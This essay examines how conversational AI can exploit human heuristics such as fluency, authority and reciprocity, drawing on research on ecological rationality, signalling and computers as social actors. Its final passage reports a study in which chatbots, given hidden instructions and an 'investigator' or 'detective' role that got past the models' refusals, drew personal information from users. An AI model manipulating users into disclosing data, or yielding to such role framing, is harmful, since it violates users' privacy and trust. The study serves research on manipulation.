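# How AI systems can exploit reliable human mental shortcuts

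## What is a heuristic, and when is it rational to rely on one?

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. A shopper uses one when she buys the brand she has heard of, as does a patient who trusts whoever wears the white coat. Every heuristic relies on a cue, which is something a person can observe (a familiar name, a title, a favour) and uses to infer something she cannot observe, such as quality or goodwill. Conversational AI, meaning a system built on a large language model that exchanges messages or speech with a user, can produce many of these cues with almost no effort, whether or not the quality or goodwill is real. How much harm that can do depends on why people rely on the cues, which psychologists have debated for about fifty years.

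Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist who started much of this research in the 1950s, compared human rationality to a pair of scissors. One blade is the mind, with its limited time, memory and power to calculate. The other is the environment in which someone has to judge, especially which things tend to go together there. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer warns in *Why Heuristics Work* that a researcher who studies only the mind may mistake a well-adapted rule for a mental defect. On the resulting view, which he named ecological rationality, a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which a person uses it.

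### Choosing the larger of two cities

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested the idea on a deliberately simple problem, judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They proposed a rule called take-the-best, which a person can follow from memory.

1. If she recognises only one of the two cities, she chooses it. If she recognises neither, she guesses.
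2. If she recognises both, she thinks of the most reliable cue she knows and checks it for each city.
3. If one city has the feature and the other does not, or she doesn't know whether it does, she stops and chooses the city that has it.
4. Otherwise she moves on to the next most reliable cue. If the cues run out, she guesses.

Here, a cue's reliability means its validity, which is how often it points to the right answer in a given environment. When the task is to pick the larger of two cities, validity is the share of pairs in which the city with the feature is larger, counting only pairs where one city has the feature and the other does not. Six of the 83 cities that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used, with figures from the early 1990s, are enough to show the method.

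| City | Population | Top-division football team | State capital | One-letter licence plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 1,652,363 | yes | yes | no |
| Cologne | 953,551 | yes | no | yes |
| Essen | 626,973 | no | no | yes |
| Dortmund | 599,055 | yes | no | no |
| Düsseldorf | 575,794 | no | yes | yes |
| Duisburg | 535,447 | no | no | no |

A cue's validity depends on which cities are being compared. Three of the cities in the small table have a football team and three do not, which makes nine pairs of a city with a team and a city without one. The city with the team is larger in eight of these pairs; the exception is Dortmund, which has a team but is smaller than Essen. The football cue's validity is therefore 8/9, or 89%, compared with 87% across all 83 cities. The state-capital cue can be used in eight pairs and points to the larger city in five, so its validity is 63%, compared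 with 77% in the full set.

Now suppose the person has heard of both Hamburg and Cologne. The best cue is whether a city is the national capital. It has a validity of 100% but separates only 2% of all pairs, and it doesn't help here because neither city is the capital. The next cue is having hosted an exposition, with a validity of 91%, but both cities have. Both also have a football team and are on the Intercity rail line. The fifth cue is being a state capital. Hamburg is one and Cologne isn't, so she stops there and answers Hamburg, which is right. She never reaches the licence plate cue, which has a validity of 75% and would have pointed to Cologne.

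The first step of the rule, going by recognition alone, can work surprisingly well. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger. About two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego, as did all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. This is more an anecdote than an experiment, but the explanation is sensible. Newspapers mention big cities more often than small ones, so not recognising a city's name is evidence that it is small. In a proper test, 22 Chicago students picked the German city they recognised in about 90% of the pairs where they recognised only one.

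### Why leaving information out can help

The usual defence of mental shortcuts is that they save effort but lose some accuracy. *Homo Heuristicus*, by Gigerenzer and Brighton, makes the stronger claim that ignoring information sometimes makes a person more accurate, even when the information takes no effort to get.

*Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) reports how take-the-best compared with other rules, mainly multiple regression, on 20 data sets, including the German cities. Multiple regression is the standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight and adds them up. On the data used to set the weights, regression got 77% of the answers right and take-the-best got 75%. On new cases, take-the-best did better, getting 71% right to regression's 68%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression, which uses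 every cue.

The flip happens because any sample of experience mixes lasting patterns with accidents. A flexible method fits both, and the accidents do not come back. Statisticians write the expected error of a prediction as a sum:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average answer, over many possible samples, is from the truth. Variance is how much the answer changes from one sample to another. Noise is the error that no method can remove. A simple rule may have more bias than a complex one and still be more accurate, because it has much less variance.

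Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 observations. Curves with more bends fitted the sample more closely, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree four) best predicted temperatures outside it. More complex curves did worse because they also fitted chance variation in the sample. Take-the-best benefits in a similar way. It ignores how the cues depend on one another, so it has fewer quantities to estimate from a small sample, which reduces the risk of estimation error.

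Gigerenzer describes a comparison of twelve sophisticated methods for dividing an investor's money among assets with the rule of splitting it equally. None of the twelve beat the equal split on various financial measures. With 50 assets, the sophisticated methods would have needed about 500 years of market data to beat it.

Simple rules are not better in general. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment that should have suited take-the-best because the rule had zero bias there, but a more elaborate version still predicted better. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, list features that determine which rule predicts better, including how predictable the outcome is, how much data there is and how far the cues duplicate one another. They also discuss the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that simple rules will fail against competitors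 who respond to them. A simulation shows only how well a rule would do if somebody followed it. Showing that people do follow it requires separate evidence, which is stronger for recognition than for some of the other rules.

### Two readings of the same behaviour

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began a series of experiments that grew into the heuristics-and-biases programme and gave the word "heuristic" a more negative connotation. In one well-known problem, people read a description of a woman called Linda that suggests she is a feminist and gives no hint that she works in a bank. Most then judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first probability can never exceed the second. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge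 probability by resemblance, so the option that mentions feminism seems more likely because Linda sounds like a feminist. Resemblance is often a decent guide to probability, but in this problem it leads most people to the same mistake.

That sameness makes the mistake a bias rather than a slip. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who has studied individual differences on such problems, adds that people who get one wrong tend to get others wrong too. Momentary lapses of attention would not produce that pattern.

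Researchers on the ecological side, such as Todd and Gigerenzer, would judge a rule by its accuracy and speed in real environments, and much less by whether each answer obeys the laws of logic and probability. A defender of people's answers to the Linda problem can reply that listeners expect a description to be relevant, and so take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible". In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) complains that when judgement and norm disagreed, the other camp always blamed the mind and never the norm. He also reports that his group repeated a famous study of how people estimate the frequency of letters and found no systematic bias. He acknowledges that he is a party to the dispute, which matters when weighing his history of it.

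The two camps disagree less than their polemics suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton grant that the heuristics-and-biases researchers repeatedly called heuristics sometimes good and sometimes bad, but complain that those researchers designed almost every experiment to catch the bad cases. The two sides predict much the same thing about deception. When a cue no longer goes with what it stands for, people who rely on it will err in a direction that others can foresee. The two sides would disagree about whether the error reflects a flaw in the person's reasoning or a good rule applied in the wrong environment.

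### The cues people use on one another

A city's size doesn't change in response to someone's guess about it, but most of the cues that matter in conversation come from other people, who can respond to the person judging them. Seven of these cues matter most for conversational AI.

| Cue | What a person notices | What it normally indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A statement is easy to take in | She has met it before, or the writer understands the subject |
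| Number of arguments | The speaker offers many reasons | There is a good deal of evidence for the claim |
| Authority | A title, a uniform, an expert manner | Training and competence |
| Reciprocity | Someone does her a favour or makes a concession | Goodwill, and a partner worth cooperating with |
| Liking | Warmth, similarity, praise | Someone who wishes her well |
| Consensus | Many others believe it or do it | Many people have tried it and found it sound |
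| Defaults | One option is already selected | Somebody informed thought it suited most people |

Four of the seven are among the principles of influence that the social psychologist Robert Cialdini set out in his 1984 book *Influence*: reciprocity, liking, authority and consensus, which he calls social proof. Cialdini drew partly on laboratory experiments and partly on watching professional persuaders, including salespeople and fundraisers. His list is therefore a good guide to what influences people, but it does not measure how often each cue is right, which an ecological account must address.

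Gigerenzer gives conditions under which several related rules are sound. Copying the majority is sound when the environment changes slowly and finding out for oneself takes a lot of time or effort. Answering cooperation with cooperation is sound when the partner follows the same rule. Counting reasons without weighing them works when the reasons are about equally good and do not repeat one another. Relying on ease of recognition requires only a validity above 50%, which is better than chance.

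Relying on a default is sound when the people who set it share the values of the people who accept it. Defaults can also influence many people at once. Gigerenzer cites figures that put potential organ donors at 28% of Americans and 99.9% of the French. He attributes the gap to the law, because the French are donors unless they opt out, while most Americans have to opt in.

A person can seldom check conditions like these in the middle of a conversation. She has no quick way to tell whether three of the reasons on the list are the same reason in different words. People do adjust to some extent. Gigerenzer describes a Stanford experiment in which participants had to say which was larger, Chernobyl or "Heingjing", a city the experimenter had invented. Many chose Heingjing, presumably because they knew that Chernobyl was famous for something other than its size. But he also reports that people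 seem to lose this flexibility once they have got used to a rule and the experimenter then changes the environment.

### Persuasion, manipulation and language models

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions through any kind of communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A doctor who mentions her qualifications and an actor who puts on a white coat both prompt a patient to rely on the same heuristic, but only the actor is manipulating him. So appealing to a heuristic is not manipulative in itself. The line is harder to draw when a speaker selects true statements to mislead, or gives sincere praise that also helps sell something.

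To exploit a heuristic is to produce a cue without the quality it normally signals, causing the person who relies on the cue to act against their own interests. Nobody has to intend this. For example, a system trained to write well can write as fluently as an expert about a subject it gets wrong.

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers to make it an assistant with a particular manner. The business that deploys it usually adds written instructions that the user does not see. For example, an instruction to talk like a doctor immediately changes how the model words its replies but does not add to its medical knowledge.

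## When does a reliable shortcut become exploitable?

In a 2003 objection to simple heuristics, Kim Sterelny expected them to go wrong in social judgements, such as whether someone is lying or will be a reliable partner. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote. His objection rests on the fact that a liar can watch his listener's face and change the story, while a ball's path doesn't depend on what the fielder expects. Hertwig and colleagues quote him as wanting experiments or models of these social judgements.

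### A tournament of simple rules

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020), in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, replied with a computer tournament. Ten strategies played one another in randomly generated games. In each game, two players choose an action at the same time, and their choices together determine how many points each gets. In the paper's example, one player ("her" in the table) picks a row and the other ("him") picks a column.

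| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 58 for her, 57 for him | 32 for her, 89 for him | 94 for her, 41 for him |
| Middle | 34 for her, 46 for him | 23 for her, 31 for him | 37 for her, 16 for him |
| Down | 70 for her, 74 for him | 41 for her, 12 for him | 23 for her, 53 for him |

A row player who uses the Level-1 rule ignores the other player's points and picks the row with the highest average for herself. Up averages 61 points, Down 45 and Middle 31, so she plays Up. A player who uses MaxMin picks the row whose worst result is highest, which here is also Up. A Level-2 player assumes that the opponent uses Level-1 and picks the best reply to that. The most demanding strategy is to play the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone (here, Down and Left).

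Spiliopoulos and Hertwig varied the number of actions from 2 to 20 and hid up to 80% of the points from the players. They also varied whether the players' interests tended to coincide, conflict or be unrelated. This gave 969 environments, with 25,000 games in each. They scored each strategy by its average result against all the opponents and by its result against the opponent it did worst against. A third score ranked the strategies across every possible mix of opponents.

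| Strategy | Average opponent, all environments | Rank across mixes of opponents (0–100) | Worst opponent, unrelated interests | Worst opponent, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 27.4 | 76 | 22.2 | −23.5 |
| Level-2 | 24.7 | 65 | 7.6 | −39.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 21.2 | 54 | 6.0 | −8.7 |
| MaxMin | 17.5 | 45 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
| Random choice | 1.3 | 6 | −0.6 | −15.3 |

Against an average opponent, Level-1 beat the Nash equilibrium while using much less information. Only a close variant of Level-1, which first rules out moves that would never make sense for the opponent, did slightly better. Hertwig and colleagues take this as evidence against Sterelny, but part of Level-1's lead over the Nash equilibrium arose because the tournament's Nash player chose at random whenever a game had no equilibrium in definite moves. This happened in 93% of the largest games with conflicting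 interests. In games that did have such an equilibrium, the Nash player did about as well as Level-1 on average.

In the last column of the table, a Level-1 player does worse than someone choosing at random when interests conflict and the opponent is the worst one possible. The example game suggests why. An opponent who knows that she will play Up can choose Centre, which gives him 89 points and leaves her with 32, the lowest number in her row. If he had used Level-1, he would have chosen Left and she would have got 58. Being predictable is more harmful to her when interests conflict, because the reply that suits him then usually hurts her. When interests are unrelated, it does her little harm, because his reply is as likely to help her as to hurt her.

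Even this worst case is milder than deception. The players in the tournament don't communicate, and the computer hides points at random, whereas a swindler would hide the ones that matter. Each game is separate, so players can't build reputations or learn an opponent's habits. Most importantly, Level-1 takes no information from the opponent, so the opponent can't mislead it with false information. Someone who trusts a fluent explanation or a confident expert relies on information that the other party supplies and could falsify. The tournament therefore doesn't resolve Sterelny's concern about liars.

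### Benign and hostile environments

In *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, a Quillette review of a 2021 book by Steven Pinker, Keith Stanovich distinguishes between environments that are benign and hostile for fast, automatic thinking. A benign environment contains useful cues, and nobody in it adjusts their behaviour to exploit people who rely on them. A hostile environment has few usable cues or misleading ones. A benign environment can turn hostile when others work out which cues people use and arrange them for their own advantage. Stanovich's example is the advertising industry, which he puts at $350 billion a year.

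When a seller has arranged the cues a person relies on, her mistakes will mostly benefit the seller. If she had no useful cues, she would have to guess, and her mistakes would fall in all directions.

Stanovich advises people in hostile environments to override their automatic responses with slow, deliberate reasoning. This is sensible, but it assumes that people know when an environment is hostile. They also can't reason carefully about everything they read. Whether to override a shortcut depends on how reliable its cue still is, and can be worked out with simple probability.

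### How much a fluent statement is worth

People tend to believe a statement more readily when it is fluent, meaning easy to take in, and psychologists have often treated this as a bias. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, asked when it is justified. They used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

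P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the probability that a statement is true given that it is fluent. P(true) is the base rate, the share of true statements among all those a person encounters.

Suppose a reader sees 1,000 statements, of which 800 are true, and that 70% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones read fluently. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) She sees 560 fluent true statements and 60 fluent false ones, so about 90% of the fluent statements are true. Only 63% of the awkward statements are true, so fluency is a useful cue here.

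Suppose that a language model makes false statements as fluent as true ones. Then 140 false statements read fluently instead of 60, and a fluent statement is true 80% of the time. This is the same as the base rate, so fluency no longer helps a reader tell true statements from false ones. Suppose also that the speaker chooses what to say, and that only 30% of the statements he chooses are true. Then a fluent statement from him is true 30% of the time, but a reader who has kept her old habits still believes it with 90% confidence.

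| Environment | Fluent and true | Fluent and false | Chance that a fluent statement is true | Chance that an awkward statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 560 | 60 | 90% | 63% |
| False statements equally fluent | 560 | 140 | 80% | 80% |
| Equally fluent, and only 30% true | 210 | 490 | 30% | 30% |

The same calculation in odds shows where the damage comes from:

odds that a fluent statement is true = odds that any statement is true × (fluent share of true statements ÷ fluent share of false statements)

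In the original environment, the odds that a fluent statement is true are 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1. Faking fluency reduces the 7/3 to 1, and choosing mostly false statements reduces the 4 to 3/7. In this example the choice of statements does more harm than the faking, so fluent writing matters most when it serves someone with a reason to mislead. Even if the speaker chose the same statements without making them any more fluent, a fluent statement would be true only half the time.

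Reber and Unkelbach's own defence of fluency depends heavily on the base rate. They focus on statements that have become fluent through repetition, and assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The formula then reduces to P(true), so a fluent statement is more likely true than false as long as most of what a person hears is true. They expect this to be the case partly because speakers normally say what they believe. They also argue that the true figure for the present height of the pyramid of Cheops should come up more often than any particular false one, because there is only one true figure and any number of false ones. Finally, they cite a study that found inaccuracies in under 2% of the cancer information it checked on Wikipedia.

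These reasons are good in ordinary life, but they assume that nobody is choosing what gets repeated in order to mislead. Reber and Unkelbach themselves name product marketing and political campaigns as exceptions. Knowing that a source is untrustworthy gives only partial protection, because people may forget who made a claim before they forget the claim.

They also estimate what happens when people rely on fluency only weakly. In an earlier experiment, students judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of the fluent statements are true, someone who answers this way is right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If only 30% are true, that person is right 46% of the time. The reader in the example, who trusts fluency completely, would go from 90% right to 30%. Weak reliance loses most of the benefit of a good cue but avoids most of the harm from a bad one, which is one reason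 not to treat the 90% as a forecast of how real people behave.

### When it pays to check

Whether a reader should check a statement depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that checking takes 1 unit of time or effort and always reveals the truth, and that acting on a false belief wastes 6 units. If a statement has probability p of being true, accepting it unchecked wastes an average of 6 × (1 − p) units. Checking is worthwhile when this is more than 1, which happens when p is below 5/6, or about 83%.

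In the original environment, a fluent statement is true 90% of the time. Accepting it has an expected loss of about 0.6, so checking isn't worth the effort. An awkward statement is true 63% of the time, and accepting it has an expected loss of 2.2, so she should check it. "Accept what reads easily and check the rest" is therefore her best available policy. The total losses over 1,000 statements show how quickly that changes.

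| Environment | Accept fluent statements, check the rest | Check everything | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 740 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| False statements equally fluent | 1,140 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Equally fluent, and only 30% true | 3,240 | 1,000 | 4,200 |

The rule that had the lowest loss of the three does slightly worse than checking everything once fluency is easy to fake. Its loss becomes more than three times as high once the speaker also chooses mostly false statements. The reader is still 90% confident, so she calculates that checking isn't worth it, and without checking she doesn't find out that her confidence is misplaced.

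The threshold depends on the stakes and how much effort checking takes. If checking took half as much effort, she should check any statement with less than about a 92% chance of being true, including fluent ones in the original environment.

### Four conditions for exploitation

A mental shortcut is most exploitable when the cue it relies on is easy to fake, the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, feedback is slow or absent, and the listener cannot tell whether she is in an environment where the cue is reliable. The first two conditions cause the listener's loss, and the last two let it continue.

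Divergent interests matter because a speaker who wants what the listener wants has little reason to say anything false. Similarly, the tournament's "social maximum" strategy aims for the highest combined score, so it relies on the other player doing the same. Against an average opponent, it came first with 44.8 points when interests tended to coincide, but scored only 3.4 when they conflicted. Most real cases are somewhere in between. For example, a shop and its customer both want her to find a coat that fits, but they may disagree about how much she should spend.

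People can learn some patterns without feedback. In an experiment described by Hertwig and colleagues, participants put prices on gambles without learning the outcomes. Some saw gambles in which large prizes were unlikely, as they usually are in life, while others saw gambles in which large prizes were likely. Later, the participants chose between a sure payment and a gamble with an unknown chance of winning. When the prize was large, those who had seen likely large prizes took the gamble about three times in five, compared with about one time in five for the other group. But these participants had seen both the prize and the odds during the first stage. A reader sees how fluent a statement is but usually does not see whether it is true, so she cannot notice when fluency no longer predicts truth.

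The remaining condition, which follows from the arithmetic, is that the reader can't tell from the cue alone that a speaker is unreliable. If she knew that only 30% of the speaker's statements were true, she would check everything he said. But his false statements read just like true ones, and he has no reason to reveal that he is unreliable. She may have other evidence, such as knowing who runs a website or who profits from a sale, and people do have mental checks on what others tell them.

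### Why some cues were hard to fake

Hertwig and colleagues argue that researchers need to explain what produces the pattern a heuristic relies on, not just list the environments where the heuristic works. Without that explanation, they cannot predict when the heuristic will stop working. For cues that people send one another, economists' theory of costly signals is a good candidate explanation. Stafford notes in *When trusted signals collapse* that evolutionary biologists use this theory too.

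In the economic version, which Michael Spence set out in 1973, a signal is reliable when it is worth sending only for those who have the quality it indicates. Suppose a carefully tailored job application raises an applicant's expected pay by $10. An able programmer understands the job quickly and can write the application in $4 worth of time, while a weaker one needs $15 worth. Only the able programmer will bother, so an employer can treat tailoring as a sign of ability, even if the application itself contains little information. If it cost everybody $4, everybody would write one, and tailoring would no longer distinguish able programmers from weaker ones. The signal is informative because of the difference in cost, and a language model that writes the application for a few cents removes that difference.

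*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers send a short proposal with a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that wrote a proposal for them. Employers could not see who had used it, but the researchers could.

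The researchers used a language model to score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. The total ran from 0 to 18 and gave double weight to tailoring. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They estimated effort by measuring the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

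In that earlier period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. This was a considerable advantage, since bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Employers seemed to value tailoring in particular. Correct English, a professional tone and a list of relevant skills had no detectable value once tailoring was taken into account, perhaps because a worker could polish one letter and send it everywhere. The same worker's applications tended to score higher when the worker spent longer on them, and among hired workers, more effort on the application was associated with a better chance of completing the job successfully.

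By the spring of 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, although workers were spending less time on each application. A one-standard-deviation increase in score was now worth between $10.82 and $14.85, depending on the analysis. Because scores had also become more spread out, the value of a single point had fallen more steeply, from about $9 to about $3 or less. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took more time now tended to score lower, a reversal of the earlier pattern. A high score no longer predicted that a hired worker would complete the job successfully.

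Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers would hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The real market had not reached that point in 2024, when employers still placed some value on tailoring. The simulated employers lose almost nothing, because they pay less able workers lower wages. Most of the harm falls on able workers who can no longer show their ability. This is more a broken cue than a clear case of exploitation, since nobody has to deceive anyone and the employers who rely on the cue lose little.

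Other studies of job applications found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Columbia Business School reports experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not win them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which had less influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly. So a model can improve a cue without changing readers' decisions if it mainly improves the parts they give little weight.

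### Learning to read a cue differently

Employers on Freelancer.com also came to rely less on tailored cover letters and more on work histories after the site introduced a writing tool. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared workers with and without access to the tool and found that access made cover letters more closely tailored. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The fall was immediate and was larger for experienced employers.

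The fall was immediate, which was probably too quick for employers to have learned from jobs that went badly. They may have recognised the machine's style, or noticed that everyone's letter was suddenly well tailored. It is also unclear how good the replacement cue is. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can observe about a worker, including reputation on the site, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers who stop relying on letters may have nothing as good as the letters once were.

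A laboratory experiment by Christian Unkelbach in 2007 shows that people can even learn to reverse how they interpret a cue. As Reber and Unkelbach describe it, participants first saw statements they could recognise as true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours" or "Aluminium is heavier than gold". The colour contrast with the background made some statements easy to read and others hard. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were true and all the hard-to-read ones were false. For the other group, it was the reverse. Both groups then judged the truth of obscure statements they were unlikely to know about, such as one on how cactuses reproduce.

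The first group judged easy-to-read statements to be true more often, which is the usual result, while the second group judged hard-to-read statements to be true more often. The reversal carried over to fluency that came from repetition. Participants who had learned from colour contrast that easy-to-read statements tended to be false also became more suspicious of statements they had seen before. This suggests that people have no fixed rule that fluent statements are true, and that they normally learn the connection from experience, where it mostly holds.

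The training made the lesson unusually easy to learn, though. Ease of reading predicted falsehood perfectly, and participants already knew the answers, so they got immediate feedback on every statement. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness has neither advantage. People may also not apply the lesson outside the setting where they learned it. Reber and Unkelbach compare this to murder mysteries, where experienced readers know that the obvious suspect is innocent but do not draw the same conclusion about real crimes.

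It is useful to limit distrust to the environment where it was learned, because it can do harm elsewhere. If the reader in the worked example learned to distrust fluent statements and then returned to the original environment, she would check the 620 fluent statements and accept the 380 awkward ones, of which 140 are false. Her total cost would be 1,460, about twice that of her old habit and more than if she had believed everything.

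## Do people treat a chatbot as a social partner and return its favours?

The fluency shortcut works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text, because the reader need not think about the writer. Returning a favour, however, is a rule for dealing with people, so a chatbot can exploit it only if users apply it to a machine. Psychologists began testing whether people do this in the early 1990s, long before computers could hold a proper conversation.

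### Being polite to a computer

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University claimed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers are machines. They called this idea "computers are social actors". People tend to assess someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. In their best-known experiment, from 1994, Nass's team tested whether people show computers the same politeness.

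Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment as closely as she could. A desktop computer presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and then set a 12-question test. It told every participant that 8 answers were right, and it praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance on a nine-point scale for adjectives such as "competent" and "warm", some on the same computer and others on an identical one in the next room. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I".

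In 1994, people who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, while those who moved to the other one gave 4.5. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of health apps, the participants later denied being polite to a machine. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves explained the result by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a living creature and usually a person, so the brain never developed a separate response to machines. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, write that people apply social rules "mindlessly". Other experiments seemed to support this. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, another review, lists findings that people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own colour-coded team.

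The 1994 result came from only 20 students. Heyselaar tested 132 people in 2022, and their average rating was 5.7 on both computers. Her study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and the original difference was about three times that size.

Heyselaar suspects that the effect depends on novelty. In the early 1990s people used computers mainly for typing and email, so a computer that taught, marked and praised itself was new. She notes that later studies found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. These results fit her explanation only loosely, since few people in 2003 were used to chatbots.

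If she is right, people will stop treating chatbots socially as they get used to them. But her experiment tested only one rule on one device, from which the original researchers had deliberately removed human touches. A chatbot, by contrast, says "I", refers back to what the user has told it and expresses sympathy. She acknowledges that her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The ratings are compatible with this, because both of her groups scored the computer about as highly as the polite group had in 1994.

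Another possibility, described in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026), is that experienced users develop separate social rules for machines. Some human habits would then carry over and others wouldn't, so each has to be tested on its own. Reciprocity has been tested the most thoroughly.

### Why returning favours is a sound rule

Researchers usually study reciprocity with a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 70 points each, and if both defect, they get 30 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets nothing. In a single game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

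When the same two people play repeatedly, however, cooperating can earn more than defecting. A player who follows a rule called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over five rounds, two such players earn 350 points each. Someone who always defects against tit for tat gets 100 points in the first round and 30 in each of the other four, a total of 220. The tit-for-tat player gets 120 from that match, only 30 fewer than if she had defected from the start. If she had cooperated in every round, she would have got nothing.

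Usually people don't know how often they will meet. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another one. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating throughout is at least as good as defecting throughout when

70 ÷ (1 − p) ≥ 100 + 30p ÷ (1 − p)

This holds when p is at least 3/7, or about 43%. Returning favours is therefore worthwhile when the partner will probably come back and responds to how she was treated. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, and tit for tat won both against more elaborate programs. The result depended on which other programs took part.

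People also return favours to strangers they may never see again, which makes the rule useful to salespeople. In a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Dennis Regan, each participant worked alongside an assistant who pretended to be another participant. In one condition, the assistant returned from a break with a Coca-Cola for each of them. Later he asked the participant to buy raffle tickets. Participants given the drink bought about twice as many tickets as those given nothing, and a ticket cost more than the drink. The favour worked even on participants who didn't much like him. Jerry Burger and colleagues later found that a favour has much less effect after a week, so someone trying to exploit one does better to ask soon, which is easy in a conversation.

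The good reasons for returning a person's favour don't apply to a chatbot's. A person's favour normally takes time or money, so it is some evidence of goodwill. A chatbot's help costs its operator very little, and the operator can offer the same help to millions of people. Anything the user gives in return goes to the operator. The user may well use the chatbot again, but it will usually be just as helpful if she gives nothing back.

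### Early experiments with helpful computers

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return a computer's favours. The 76 participants first searched for information on a computer, which gave half of them very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. Then either the same computer or an identical one asked for help with a dull task, comparing colours on the screen so that it could build a palette to suit human eyes. Participants could do as many comparisons as they liked.

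Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed at the same computer did an average of 11.0 comparisons and spent 104 seconds on the task, while those who moved to the other computer did 5.9 and spent 60 seconds. Both groups had received the same help, so general gratitude or a good mood can't explain the difference. The people who stayed also got more comparisons right, though perhaps only because they did more of them. Among people who had received mediocre results, those who stayed at the same computer did worse work than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

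A less social explanation is that a person whose computer has just found exactly what she needed may expect it to make good use of her answers, and so may think the task more worthwhile. The experiment is about as old as the politeness study, so Heyselaar's point about novelty applies here too.

Reciprocity can also involve confidences, since a person who hears something private often feels she should reveal something similar. In *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), a computer asked people questions such as what they felt most guilty about. In one version, it first disclosed something about itself, such as that users rarely needed its full speed. People were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer did this and when its questions became intimate gradually. In a second experiment, an intimate exchange affected how people later behaved as consumers.

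### Chatbots designed to collect personal data

A language model can do this far more convincingly than Moon's computer could. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built chatbots with hidden instructions to collect personal data. The underlying models refused to collect it when simply told to, but complied when the instructions gave them a role such as "investigator" or "detective". The researchers combined four sets of instructions with three models and randomly assigned 502 people to the twelve resulting chatbots. They told participants only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and explained its real purpose afterwards.

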